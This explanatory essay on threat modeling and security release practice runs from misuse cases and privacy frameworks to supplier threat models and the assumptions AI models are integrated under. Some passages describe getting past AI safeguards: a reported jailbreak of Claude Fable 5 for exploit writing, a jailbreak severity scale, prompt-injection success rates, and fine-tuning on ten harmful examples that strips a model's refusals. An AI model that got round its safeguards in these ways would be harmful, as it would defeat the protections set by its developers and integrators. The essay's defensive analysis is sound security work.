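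Even Microsoft, which has the longest experience with bug bars, has had difficulty extending its own. It has a working scale for harm to its users' data but not for the harms that capability thresholds address. It rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without any action by that user, and as Important if the user has to click something. It gives no severity rating to harmful content, including content on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and only classifies reports of it as in or out of scope for investigation.

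AI developers also keep more discretion than a bug bar allows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' policies and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several policies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how differently two parties can rate the same AI risk. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers reportedly got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had it find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The US government considered this a national security matter and imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic called it a borderline case of routine defensive work, because several weaker models could do the same thing. Both sides had interests at stake,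 so the dispute is a less clean test of expert agreement than Wunder and colleagues' study. But they also used different baselines, since the governmentjudged what the model could do and Anthropic judged what it added to existing tools.

Shortly afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rater adds up scores for four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily attackers can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, applying the scale would have settled the June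 dispute in the company's favour.

Like DREAD, the draft adds up ordered categories and includes discoverability. A technique scores 0 on discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, and gets full marks once it is public. The draft also borrows the bug bar's best rule, which lets raters raise the calculated level but never lower it.

A rating measured against existing tools can go out of date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found it before any other tool could would have rated highly then, but the same behaviour rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Comparing against existing tools is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds. But if each developer compares its model with its competitors' models, all the ratings could stay low while all the models become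 more capable of causing harm.

AI developers could find out how consistent their judgments are by copying Wunder and colleagues' design. They would give two groups of assessors the same test results, ask each group which thresholds the model has reached, and ask again nine months later. Wide disagreement would mean that a model's safeguards depend on who assessed it, though close agreement wouldn't prove the assessors right, as with overlapping lists of threats.

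## How does threat modeling handle harm to people outside the system?

Each STRIDE category describes a way of breaking a system's rules, so STRIDE gives teams no reason to list harmful acts that the rules allow, and teams can't rate a threat that nobody has listed. For example, a member of a photo site might post pictures of a neighbour's house with the hours when it is empty. The information disclosure category doesn't cover this, because it concerns people who see data without permission, and the member chose who could see the pictures. The neighbour, who has no account, doesn't appear on the diagram either.

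Since 1999, researchers have proposed several methods that start from the harm or from the people involved. A team can use any of them to describe the burglary, but there is much less evidence that these methods lead a team to think of it.

### Abuse cases and misuse cases

Programmers often describe what a product should do in use cases, which are short accounts of someone using it for a purpose. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapted this method to describe harm. An abuse case is an interaction that harms the system, one of the people or programs using it, or anyone else with a stake in it. The account has to continue until somebody suffers actual harm, so the theft of an encryption key isn't an abuse case until the thief uses the key to read a message or publishes the key.

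The analyst works one step behind the ordinary use cases:

1. List the legitimate users who might turn malicious, and add any likely intruders.
2. Name the harmful interactions each of them could have with the system.
3. Once the design is clear enough, describe each interaction, the harm, and the range of privileges the attacker might abuse.
4. Check that every case ends in harm, that the level of detail is even, and that no critical case is missing.

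Each attacker gets a profile of resources, skills and objectives. McDermott and Fox's example is an online laboratory where students practise attacking and defending computers. One attacker, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and gives up after about 24 hours. Another, the "Nazgul", has an organisation's budget, can design operating systems and may spend 90 days on the attack. Some defences, such as a 40-bit encryption key, would stop the Script Kiddie but not the Nazgul. To test the defences, McDermott and Fox suggested forming a team with the same skills and resources as the attacker.

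In the fully worked abuse case, the Script Kiddie breaks in and reads the exercises. STRIDE would cover the break-in. The abuse case adds that the break-in matters because the laboratory's users would be responsible for "increasing the abilities of the Script Kiddie". The eventual victims are whoever the Script Kiddie attacks next.

Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, developed a similar idea with a more detailed template. The photo company could fill in its main fields like this:

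| Field | The photo company's entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Advertise an empty house |
| Misuser profile | An ordinary member with no technical skill who knows a neighbour's habits |
| Preconditions, which the site controls | Members can add captions and choose who sees a picture |
| Assumptions, which it can't control | The house really is empty at the stated hours |
| Basic path | 1. The member photographs the house. 2. The member uploads the pictures. 3. The member adds the address and hours. 4. The member shares the pictures with burglars. 5. The burglars break in. |
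| Alternative path | At step 4, the member makes the pictures public |
| Capture points | Step 3: software flags an address combined with times of absence. Step 4: someone who sees the pictures reports them. Step 5: the burglar alarm goes off. |
| Worst-case outcome | The burglars empty the house, and nobody finds out how they chose it |
| Wanted guarantee | The company removes the pictures before anyone acts on them |
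| Stakeholders and risks | The neighbour loses property; the company loses its members' trust |

Capture points are the steps at which someone could prevent or detect the misuse. RIT's *Misuse Cases*, a set of course slides, reproduces an example in which a thief intercepts a shop operator's password and logs in with it. Listing the capture points by step shows that four of the five come at the login, after the theft. For instance, the password might fail because the operator has changed it. The template also has a field for scope, which can include the whole business and its surroundings, because the best place to stop a misuser may be physical or organisational.

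The burglary fits only one of Sindre and Opdahl's two definitions of a misuse case. It is a sequence of actions that results in loss for some stakeholder, but it is not "a function that the system should not allow", since people selling their homes also post pictures with an address and viewing times. Sindre and Opdahl did tell analysts to look for misuse that relies on normal functions, and they noted that such misuse changes the cost of a function. If a useful but inessential feature makes a dangerous misuse possible, its cost includes protection against that misuse, and the company may do better to drop the feature.

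The evidence on misuse cases is modest. *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (Wuyts, 2015) reports that Opdahl and Sindre later found, in two controlled experiments with students, that attack trees were more effective than misuse cases for identifying security threats, though they thought the two might complement each other. Those experiments concerned attacks on systems, so they don't show which technique is better for finding harm to outsiders.

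### LINDDUN and privacy

LINDDUN, which Deng and colleagues published in 2011, applies the STRIDE procedure to privacy. Its name comes from the initials of its seven categories. The definitions below follow the current version, as described in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* by Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues.

| Category | Example from the photo site |
|---|---|
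| Linking: connecting data or actions to learn more about someone | Upload times show when a member is usually away |
| Identifying: learning who someone is | A face in a picture identifies a person who has no account |
| Non-repudiation: being able to attribute a claim or action to someone | A log proves that a member looked at a certain picture |
| Detecting: working out someone's involvement by observation | An error message reveals that an email address has an account |
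| Data disclosure: collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much personal data | The site keeps the location recorded in each picture without needing it |
| Unawareness and unintervenability: not informing people or giving them control | A person in a picture can't find out that it exists |
| Non-compliance: departing from law, standards or good practice | The site keeps pictures that the law requires it to delete |

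The analyst draws the usual data-flow diagram and uses a table to match threat categories to the diagram's elements. For each match, such as the "identifying" category with the photo store, the analyst consults a threat tree. The analyst then records assumptions, writes up the threats that apply, ranks them, turns them into requirements and chooses remedies. Unlike STRIDE, this procedure can reveal a threat to someone who never uses the site, if the site holds data about them.

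STRIDE and LINDDUN sometimes lead to opposite conclusions. Under STRIDE, the log of who viewed which picture is a protection because it stops members from denying what they did. Under LINDDUN, the same log can be a threat for the same reason. Wuyts considers this kind of threat relevant mainly to specialised systems such as electronic voting and whistle-blowing, but a company that uses both methods still has to decide whose interests the log should serve.

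Wuyts measured how well people apply LINDDUN. Three teams working from early requirements had an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.375. In a larger study, 54 students in 27 teams analysed a system for reading and controlling household energy meters. Their precision was 0.71 and recall 0.56, and a team took about 33 hours. Recall was higher than the 0.36 in Scandariato and colleagues' STRIDE study, but Wuyts warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the comparison. The systems differed, and the LINDDUN students could combine similar threats, so the reference list had 22 entries instead of 214. Each study also scored students against its own method's catalogue, so the figures don't show whether LINDDUN finds harms that STRIDE misses.

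This time the students did estimate how much they had found. Fifty-eight percent thought they had found between half and three quarters of the threats, and 29 percent thought they had found more. Wuyts concluded that they tended to overestimate themselves, but that seems too harsh on the majority, since the average recall of 0.56 falls within the range they chose.

A smaller study compared the method itself with independent judgment. Three privacy researchers who didn't know LINDDUN analysed the energy system using their own expertise, while two LINDDUN experts applied the method as fully as possible. The method produced 22 threats, and the researchers found 13 that it had missed. Of all the known threats, LINDDUN therefore found

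22 / (22 + 13) = 0.63

The researchers missed 11 of LINDDUN's threats, but they also found some that LINDDUN missed. All three identified inference, in which someone works out new facts from data that may be anonymous. LINDDUN also lacked threats about collecting more data than necessary, which its data disclosure category now covers. The most senior researcher also raised harms to society, which Wuyts considered less critical for a method concerned mainly with individuals. Five experts and one system are too few for a reliable percentage, but a list of privacy categories clearly misses some threats too.

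Langthaler and colleagues tried a lighter version in which a group works through 35 threat cards. Their team of three, none of whom had used LINDDUN or STRIDE before, analysed a plan for charging electric cars within a community that shares renewable energy. They found the privacy weakness they had deliberately put in the plan, along with others they hadn't foreseen. They couldn't assess the "detecting" category because their design diagram lacked the necessary details, such as status messages.

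### Attackers with permission

Someone who abuses a partner often has the password to the partner's devices, or bought and installed them. Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, argue that this undermines a basic assumption of security design, that authentication separates legitimate users from attackers, because the abuser is an authorised user. Most such abuse needs no technical skill, so they adopt the term "UI-bound adversary" for someone who attacks through the ordinary menus and buttons. Security research on insiders nearly always concerns a company's employees rather than members of a household. In an earlier review of 40 papers on smart-home security, Slupska found only one that explicitly addressed partner violence, and it dismissed the risk.

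Slupska and Tanczer adapt four questions that Shostack uses to organise threat modeling. Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, summarises the result:

1. What are you building? Map the features that an abuser could use, such as location tracking.
2. What can go wrong? Connect those features to common forms of abuse.
3. What can we do about it? Look for design changes that would reduce the abuse.
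4. Did we do a decent job? Monitor the product for abuse to check the threat model.

Suppose a couple shares an account on the photo site. The partner who set it up can see where and when the other took each picture, delete pictures and remove the other's access. If that partner is abusive, a stronger password would only protect their control. The company could instead let either partner see who has viewed the location data and let either leave with a copy of the pictures. Even good changes can backfire. Slupska and Tanczer point out that a home camera can help an abuser spy on a partner or help a survivor feel safe, depending on who controls it.

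Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) make the most direct comparison with STRIDE in *Threat Me Right*. They propose five categories called HARMS: harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. They report that STRIDE covers only compromised accounts and exposed information, two of the five kinds of threat in Slupska and Tanczer's model. They also analysed a smart speaker with both methods. Using HARMS, they found that an abuser could set alarms for the middle of the night, have hateful messages read aloud, or register another adult as a child and impose parental controls. Using STRIDE, they identified hardware tampering, such as disconnecting the mute button.

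STRIDE and HARMS differ less in some respects than Turk and colleagues suggest. They write that gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory) doesn't fit well into any of the older frameworks, but their own STRIDE analysis includes it under repudiation, where an abuser hides or edits the speaker's logs. Harassment is the clearest gap, since it has no counterpart in STRIDE. The same three people designed HARMS and then did both analyses, so they already knew which abuses to look for. A stronger test would give STRIDE to one group of teams and HARMS to another, then compare their results with abuse that survivors of partner violence had reported.

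### Asking who gets hurt

Microsoft's harms modeling begins with people instead of attacks. A team identifies everyone a product could affect, including people who don't use it, and works through types of harm such as physical or psychological injury, lost opportunities or money, loss of privacy or liberty, and manipulation. The team judges each harm by its severity, scale (how many people it affects), probability and frequency. On the photo site, the burglary would be severe but rare and limited to one household. A feature that shows members old pictures each morning might distress a bereaved member every day. That harm involves no attacker, so a method that begins with an attacker would not find it.

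People can disagree about how to rate these factors, just as they do with DREAD scores. In its 2026 post on AI risk, Microsoft advises teams to reconsider a feature they can't defend "without unacceptable stakeholder harm", rather than accept the risk by default.

In human-centred threat modeling, researchers ask the people at risk about the threats they face. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) reports interviews with 23 researchers who study threats to groups such as immigrants, journalists and older adults. These researchers had no fixed procedure, but they typically spent a long time getting to know a community or a technology, then asked broad questions about bad experiences and how people protected themselves. The wording of the questions mattered. One researcher's participants spent half an hour describing how they protected their privacy, but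 then had almost no answer to "What does privacy mean to you?"

Participants can report harms that an engineer wouldn't think of, but they don't know about every threat. Some didn't realise that the smart televisions they used were connected to the internet. Interviewees also struggled to get their findings used and to measure how common a threat is, even with a large technology company's data. Usman and colleagues studied how researchers work, not how many threats they find, so the interviews don't show that the approach works better than a checklist.

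### Misuse scenarios for AI models

When AI developers assess dangerous capabilities, they write scenarios much like misuse cases, with an actor, a goal, steps, and capture points where someone could intervene. Anthropic assumes different actors for its two weapons thresholds, much as McDermott and Fox distinguished the Script Kiddie from the Nazgul. OpenAI's laboratory questions test how well the model helps with one step. The capture points might be the model's refusal, a check on the user's account, or a supplier's questions about an order. Listing these points beside the steps would show whether a safeguard comes before or after the user has received the dangerous help.

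The older methods find misuse by going through a product's intended uses. Sindre and Opdahl wrote the ordinary use cases first, reasoning that "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". This works for the photo company, which can list its product's functions in an afternoon, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Its developer has to start from a harm, such as an epidemic, and work backwards to the help someone would need to cause it. This can produce good scenarios, but only for harms the developer has already thought of.

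The victims may also have no contact with the model. The neighbour could recognise the house and complain to the photo company, but people infected with a pathogen would not know that a chatbot had been involved. A catastrophe that has never occurred has no victims to interview, though human-centred methods are still useful for AI harms that have already happened. One of Usman and colleagues' interviewees described people who use AI to make fake explicit images of others. The usual advice, not to share intimate pictures, does little for someone whose picture is entirely fabricated, but victims can explain how the images affect them and what help they need.

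Neither template has a field for what the misuser could have done without the system. Burglars can also find an empty house by walking past it, but the photo company would probably remove the pictures anyway, since that takes little effort. For an AI developer, comparing misuse with and without the system is central, because blocking answers about biology also affects students and doctors. McDermott and Fox came close to this comparison by defining harm as an increase in the attacker's abilities, but they didn't ask whether the Script Kiddie could find similar exercises elsewhere. A developer could easily add a field called "without the model", but filling it in would require comparing people working with the model to similar people using only other tools, and repeating the comparison as those tools improved.

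Finally, an AI model can cause harm without anyone misusing it. The templates can partly accommodate this because the actor doesn't have to be human. For example, RIT's slides include the weather as the actor that makes a car skid. If the actor is a model, capability tests can describe its skills, and its tools and permissions are its resources. Its objectives are much harder to establish, so it is reasonable to follow Rescorla's advice and assume the worst about them when designing safeguards.

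Assuming that someone has a harmful goal doesn't help with accidents. Microsoft's post describes people who overestimate an AI system, use its answers for purposes its designers didn't intend, or fail to notice its mistakes. If a parent gives a child the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot made an arithmetic error, nobody had a harmful goal. The analyst can still write down the steps and look for capture points, such as a dose calculator that checks the chatbot's arithmetic or a pharmacist who asks about the child's weight.

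## How do software makers tell integrators what their security depends on?

Makers of widely used software often publish lists of the attacks they do and don't defend against, and of what integrators must do themselves. An integrator is a developer who builds a product on someone else's platform, library or AI model. The photo company is an integrator because it bought its image library and rents the model behind its email agent. When someone finds a flaw in the photo site, these lists help settle whether the supplier or the company has to fix it. AI developers also publish documents for integrators, but much of what they can promise is a rate measured under particular conditions, which integrators often change.

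### Who is responsible for a flaw

Suppose the photo site runs on Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. In Node.js' *Security*, the project's maintainers divide everything around the program into what they trust and what they don't. They don't trust data that arrives over the network. They do trust the operating system, the code that Node.js runs and whatever that code passes to it, so harm that begins there is not a flaw in Node.js. They would classify three incidents on the photo site as follows:

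- A stranger sends a malformed request. Node.js misreads its headers, and a second request hidden inside the first gets past the site's checks. This is a vulnerability in Node.js.
- The company's code passes a member's text to a function without checking it, and the text changes how the site behaves. This is the company's mistake.
- A programmer installs a free add-on module that secretly copies private photographs. Node.js has no flaw here either, because the maintainers trust all the code it is asked to run.

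The maintainers judge every security report against this threat model, according to Node.js's reporting policy. A change to the documentation can be enough to change their judgment. If Node.js loads a configuration file by default and the documentation omits this, that counts as a vulnerability, which the maintainers may fix by updating the documentation. After that, an attack that depends on altering the file no longer counts as one, although the code is the same. This is reasonable if integrators read the documentation and protect the file, but the maintainers don't rely entirely on that. They also ask for private reports of functions that are easy to misuse, and they often improve those functions even though the resulting flaws are in other people's applications.

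The developers of Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, exclude "physically local" attacks from their threat model. In such an attack, someone has logged into a device as its user or can run programs with that user's privileges. The *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that this person can replace the browser's own files, so "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense". The developers recommend protections outside the browser, such as disk encryption, screen locks and separate accounts. The exclusion is technically sound, but it leaves out abusive partners who know the password, a type of attacker that Slupska and Tanczer found missing from security research.

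Chromium's developers decide which attacks to exclude from their threat model based on what they control. They exclude an employee getting around an employer's browser settings on an ordinary computer. On ChromeOS the same act may count as a security bug, because the browser is more closely integrated with the operating system and can enforce the settings. The developers also limit their promises to Chrome as they build it. A bug that is harmless in Chrome may be a security flaw in another product whose makers compiled the same code differently, and those makers are responsible for checking.

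News organisations use SecureDrop to receive documents from anonymous sources. A careless person can expose a source as easily as faulty software can, so SecureDrop's *Threat Model* includes assumptions about people and institutions. It assumes that the source's computer has no malware, that the computer for reading documents is never connected to a network, that the encryption methods are sound, and that the organisation will resist demands to identify its sources. A newsroom can check that its reading computer stays offline, but it can't inspect a source's computer.

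SecureDrop's developers also list what an attacker would gain by taking over each part of the system. Someone who controls the main server, for example, can read sources' codenames and documents as they arrive, and documents may stay in memory for up to 24 hours. A newsroom that discovers a break-in can use the list to work out which sources are in danger. Most of the assumptions Van Landuyt and Joosen collected came with no such indication of their effect.

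### Model files as programs

PyTorch is a library for building and running AI models. Its *Security Policy* warns that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code". A model file can contain instructions that the computer carries out, so if the photo company downloads and runs a free face-recognition model, it may also run code that a stranger put in the file.

TensorFlow's developers count a flaw as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use they have described as safe. They consider it safe to process PNG and GIF images from strangers, but not videos, based on the security history of the software that reads each format. If a malicious PNG lets an attacker take over a company's photo site through TensorFlow, the developers treat the flaw as theirs to fix, but they expect the company to protect itself from malicious videos by processing them in a sandbox, an isolated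 environment that limits what a program can reach.

PyTorch's developers offer a loading option meant to read a model's learned numbers without running any code in the file. Their policy describes it as "secure to our knowledge", but a researcher showed that a malicious file could run commands even with the option on. The researcher argued in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that people had used the option because the documentation treated it as safe. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same option. Under the policy, nothing discussed in its advice on secure use counts as a vulnerability, and that advice covers this option, but public databases list both flaws as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. If a supplier has called a feature safe and it turns out not to be, integrators can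 reasonably expect the supplier to fix it.

### An assumption that users ignored

Ray is an open-source program that spreads computing work, such as training an AI model, across many machines. According to Ray's *Security*, the developers assume a "safe network environment" and trusted code, and leave users to provide both. Anyone who can reach Ray's page for submitting jobs can run any program on the machines.

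In November 2023, researchers reported Ray's lack of a login check as a vulnerability. Ray's maker, Anyscale, replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that this was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is designed to run the code people send it, and Anyscale feared that a login would make users rely on Ray's own protection instead of securing their networks. The company still agreed to add a login as an extra layer of defence.

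The first campaign of attacks on Ray had already begun, and MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates it from September 2023 to March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second, in which attackers took over Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and searched them for passwords to other services. Users often ignored the warning about networks. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Attackers had not taken over all of them, and some were decoys set up to attract attackers.

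Ray's documented security assumptions had more influence on the official vulnerability records than on users, and they did not protect the owners of exposed servers. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still marks the original report as disputed and gives Anyscale's position. Version 2.52.0 added a login but left it off by default. In November 2025 the security firm VulnCheck registered this default as a new vulnerability, but the entry was withdrawn six days later. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* states that the entry conflicted with the earlier one and was not valid under "the vendor's product security model", so the published assumptions settled whether the default was a flaw in Ray.

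A safe network is also hard to provide. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), keeping Ray off the public internet was not enough, because attackers could reach it through a developer's Firefox or Safari browser. Ray's developers fixed this flaw in version 2.52.0. Red Hat now automatically applies network isolation, authentication and access controls to every Ray cluster that customers create on its platform for running AI software, which protects customers who have never read Ray's documentation.

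### Assumptions of use in car safety

Car manufacturers follow a stricter version of the practice. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a component, called a "safety element out of context", before knowing which vehicle it will go into. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, the supplier assumes certain safety requirements and a certain environment, builds and tests the component accordingly, and records the assumptions in a safety manual. A carmaker can rely on the supplier's work only if the real vehicle matches the assumed environment.

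Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, express this as two kinds of contract:

strong contract: if A is true, the component guarantees G

weak contract: if A and B are both true, the component also guarantees H

ZVEI's example of a steering lock that must never engage while the car is moving can illustrate both. Suppose A is the assumption that the speed signal includes a check that reveals corrupted data, and G is the guarantee that the lock engages only when the car is stationary. B might be that the car's processor runs the lock's program every 10 milliseconds, and H that the lock engages within half a second of a request. A carmaker whose processor is too slow for B loses H but keeps G. A carmaker that omits the check on the speed signal loses both guarantees and must change its design or use another component.

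Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a safety manual for its chips, also makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use. If an assumption doesn't fit the new vehicle, Renesas, another chip maker, starts an impact analysis of the mismatch. Šljivo and colleagues would reassess all of a component's contracts whenever someone modifies the component or the design of the system around it. Nobody had to make a similar check before connecting Ray to the internet.

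### What an AI developer can promise

These contracts work best when a guarantee holds every time. ZVEI's guideline contrasts hardware, which wears out, with software, which "does not fail with a certain probability". If the photo site's permission check is correct, it blocks every stranger. A language model is more like hardware, because its developer can measure how often it fails but can't show that it never will. The comparison is imperfect, though, because attackers deliberately look for a model's weak points.

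Even the 2 percent success rate in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 5 adds up. If 100 attackers like those in the test target the photo company's agent, each with an independent 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The company should therefore expect an attack to succeed.

The table below sorts some promises that an AI developer might make to the photo company.

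| Promise | What the developer can guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The rented version will not change before a stated date | The whole promise | The company asks for that exact version |
| A filter checks every request for help with weapons | That the filter runs, but only a rate for what it catches | Every request goes through the developer's own service |
| Hidden instructions rarely succeed | A rate | The tools and safeguards match those in the test, and the attackers are no better than the testers |
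| The model gives novices no significant help with a weapon | A judgment based on tests | Nobody has trained the model further or found a better way to draw out its abilities |

Google's browser engineers avoid relying on the model's behaviour at all. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* require them to assume that an attacker who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. They may not use a model to clean up dangerous data, and they have to process its output in a sandbox or restrict it to safe types, such as a list of numbers. Unlike the model, the sandbox can guarantee protection, but only against harm to the computer, so it wouldn't stop a user from reading dangerous advice.

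### What AI documentation tells integrators

AI developers state some assumptions of use, but scatter them across several kinds of document. A system card is most useful to an integrator when it clearly identifies the configuration the developer tested. Anthropic's does this by separating Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it published a model card instead of a system card, because other people would build the systems. It also told developers that they might need extra safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's own products. That warning comes close to an assumption of use in a car part's safety manual.

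Some rules in usage policies are duties that an honest integrator can fulfil. For example, Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review AI advice to consumers in high-risk areas such as law and finance. Other rules forbid misuse, such as making weapons. A ban gives the developer grounds to close an account, but it would be a mistake to count it as a safeguard in a threat model, because someone trying to make a weapon would ignore it on purpose, unlike Ray's users, who ignored a warning through carelessness. Developer guides add practical advice, such as testing an application with hostile inputs and having people review its output.

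The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to give integrators enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the technical means needed for integration, the format and maximum size of inputs, and information about the training data. It does not specifically require failure rates or the conditions under which safety results hold. The photo company could receive everything on the list and still not know whether the developer had tested the model with a tool that deletes files.

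Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that integrators have no established process for quantifying the risks they take on with a supplier's model. If the photo company writes down its assumptions about the supplier, it at least has a list of questions to ask, although it can't verify most of the answers the way a carmaker can check a speed signal.

### Changes that void the test results

The photo company can invalidate an assessment without changing the model. If the developer tested an agent's resistance to hidden instructions when the agent could only look up accounts, the result no longer applies once the company gives it a command line. In Šljivo and colleagues' terms, the set of tools is part of B. The company could repeat those tests with the new tool, but it could not realistically repeat an assessment of biological weapons, which requires specialists and dangerous test material.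 AI developers could help by specifying which changes require which new tests, and by offering to run the ones that integrators can't.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on new examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. Afterwards it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. The model is old, but the experiment shows why an integrator can't assume that earlier refusal tests still apply after fine-tuning, even if the new examples are only polite replies to customers.

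European rules set a much higher threshold for a significant change. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, an integrator who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on ten examples uses a negligible fraction of that. The threshold spares small companies from heavy obligations, but it is a poor guide to whether the original safety tests are still valid.

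If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't enforce any assumption about how people use them. Chromium's developers are in a similar position when someone controls the whole device. A user can remove the filters, train away the refusals and connect any tool, so the developer should assess what the model can do after a capable person has made those changes. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even then, the model did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in either area. That result depends on the training methods OpenAI tried in 2025, and OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone finds a better method.

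## Who decides whether software is secure enough to release?

At Microsoft, a security team outside the product team had to approve software in a Final Security Review (FSR) before release. If the two teams could not agree, senior executives decided. The review had written requirements, a reviewer who could withhold approval, and a log of exceptions for the product team to correct in the next release. AI developers have comparable written procedures, but at OpenAI the reviewers only advise. When one of OpenAI's models first seemed to reach the highest threshold in the company's framework, the framework did not yet specify the safeguards for that threshold.

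### How the review worked

Microsoft introduced the FSR in late 2002 and early 2003, and according to Lipner and Howard it had a significant effect on the default settings of Windows Server 2003. The review applied to all software covered by the mandatory SDL. Exempt products, such as games for very young children, still had to avoid weakening the security of the computer they ran on.

Suppose the photo site were a Microsoft product. Its security adviser, assigned at the start, would already have told the team which milestones it had to meet. For the FSR, the team would fill in a questionnaire, and a member of the security team would interview it. Lipner and Howard's 2005 account and Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the company's 2012 guidance for the release phase, together describe these checks:

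1. **Threat models.** The adviser checks that they are complete and up to date, and that the team has dealt with every known threat.
2. **Deferred and rejected bugs.** Reviewers look again at flaws the team has postponed or declined to fix, and compare them with the bug bar. They also recheck bugs that someone first reported as security problems and the team later reclassified as harmless.
3. **Tool results.** The adviser confirms the results of the required scanning tools and may ask the team to run others.
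4. **Attacks on similar products.** Reviewers ask whether the software would withstand newly reported attacks on its competitors or predecessors.
5. **Exceptions.** If the team can't meet a requirement, the adviser grants an exception only if the overall risk is tolerable. Teams usually ask well before the review.

For a major version, the security team also tried to break in and sometimes hired outside reviewers. Under the 2012 guidance, none of this could start until the team had finished its earlier bug reviews, threat model reviews and tool runs.

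The two accounts differ on timing. Lipner and Howard put the FSR two to six months before the software was complete, depending on the software's scope. By 2012, Microsoft told teams to plan it for four to six weeks before release, and the review could last from a few days to six weeks. A later review examines something closer to what customers will receive, but a six-week review that starts four weeks before the planned release will delay it.

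An early review also leaves time to act on a pattern of flaws. Lipner and Howard wrote that the FSR was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", because it gave top management an overall picture of how well the software would resist attack. Suppose the reviewers find that the photo site checks permissions for full-size pictures but not for thumbnails, comments or albums. Besides having the team add the three missing checks, Lipner and Howard would send it back to an earlier phase to find out why its programmers keep forgetting such checks, and perhaps to improve its training or tools.

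### Passing, exceptions and escalation

The 2012 guidance lists three outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The team has corrected every issue the review found | The adviser certifies that the project meets all SDL requirements |
| Passed with exceptions | The adviser and the team have agreed on an acceptable compromise about requirements the team could not meet | The adviser identifies the exceptions and certifies the rest; the team logs whatever remains and corrects it in the next release |
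| Escalation | The team has not met all requirements, and they cannot agree on a compromise | The adviser cannot approve the project, and the team cannot release it unless it meets the requirements or higher management decides the matter |

In an escalation, the adviser and the team wrote a joint report on the risk and why they disagreed. It usually went to both the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company. Teams typically had a business reason for not meeting security requirements, so including the second executive brought someone responsible for security into the discussion.

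A team failed immediately if it didn't follow the procedure, whether through an omission, such as not documenting required information, or through deliberate neglect. Microsoft's examples of neglect are claiming that software is "Not subject to SDL" when the evidence shows otherwise, and claiming to have passed and then releasing the software without the proper sign-off. Such cases always went to the project's executives and the executive in charge of security. The strictness makes sense because reviewers depend on what the team tells them.

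The rules are less clear on known flaws. Under the guidance, no release can pass with a known vulnerability rated Low or higher, but teams can also log "security issues not addressed in the current release" and fix them in the next one. Perhaps Microsoft intended to allow exceptions for missed tasks, such as an unfinished tool run, but not for known vulnerabilities. An adviser under deadline pressure could find support for either reading.

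The reviewer's independence also had limits. The security team was separate from the product team, but both worked for Microsoft, and the adviser who ruled on exceptions had often worked with the product team for a long time. That adviser would know where the weak points were, but might also find it harder to refuse an exception. Customers couldn't read the log of exceptions, so they couldn't judge how often a compromise was reasonable.

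### When software has no final version

A review before the final release suits a product that comes out every few years, but on a photo site that changes every week, nobody can say which version is final. Under the 2012 guidance, a team could release a public test version before meeting its security requirements, as long as it had met its privacy requirements.

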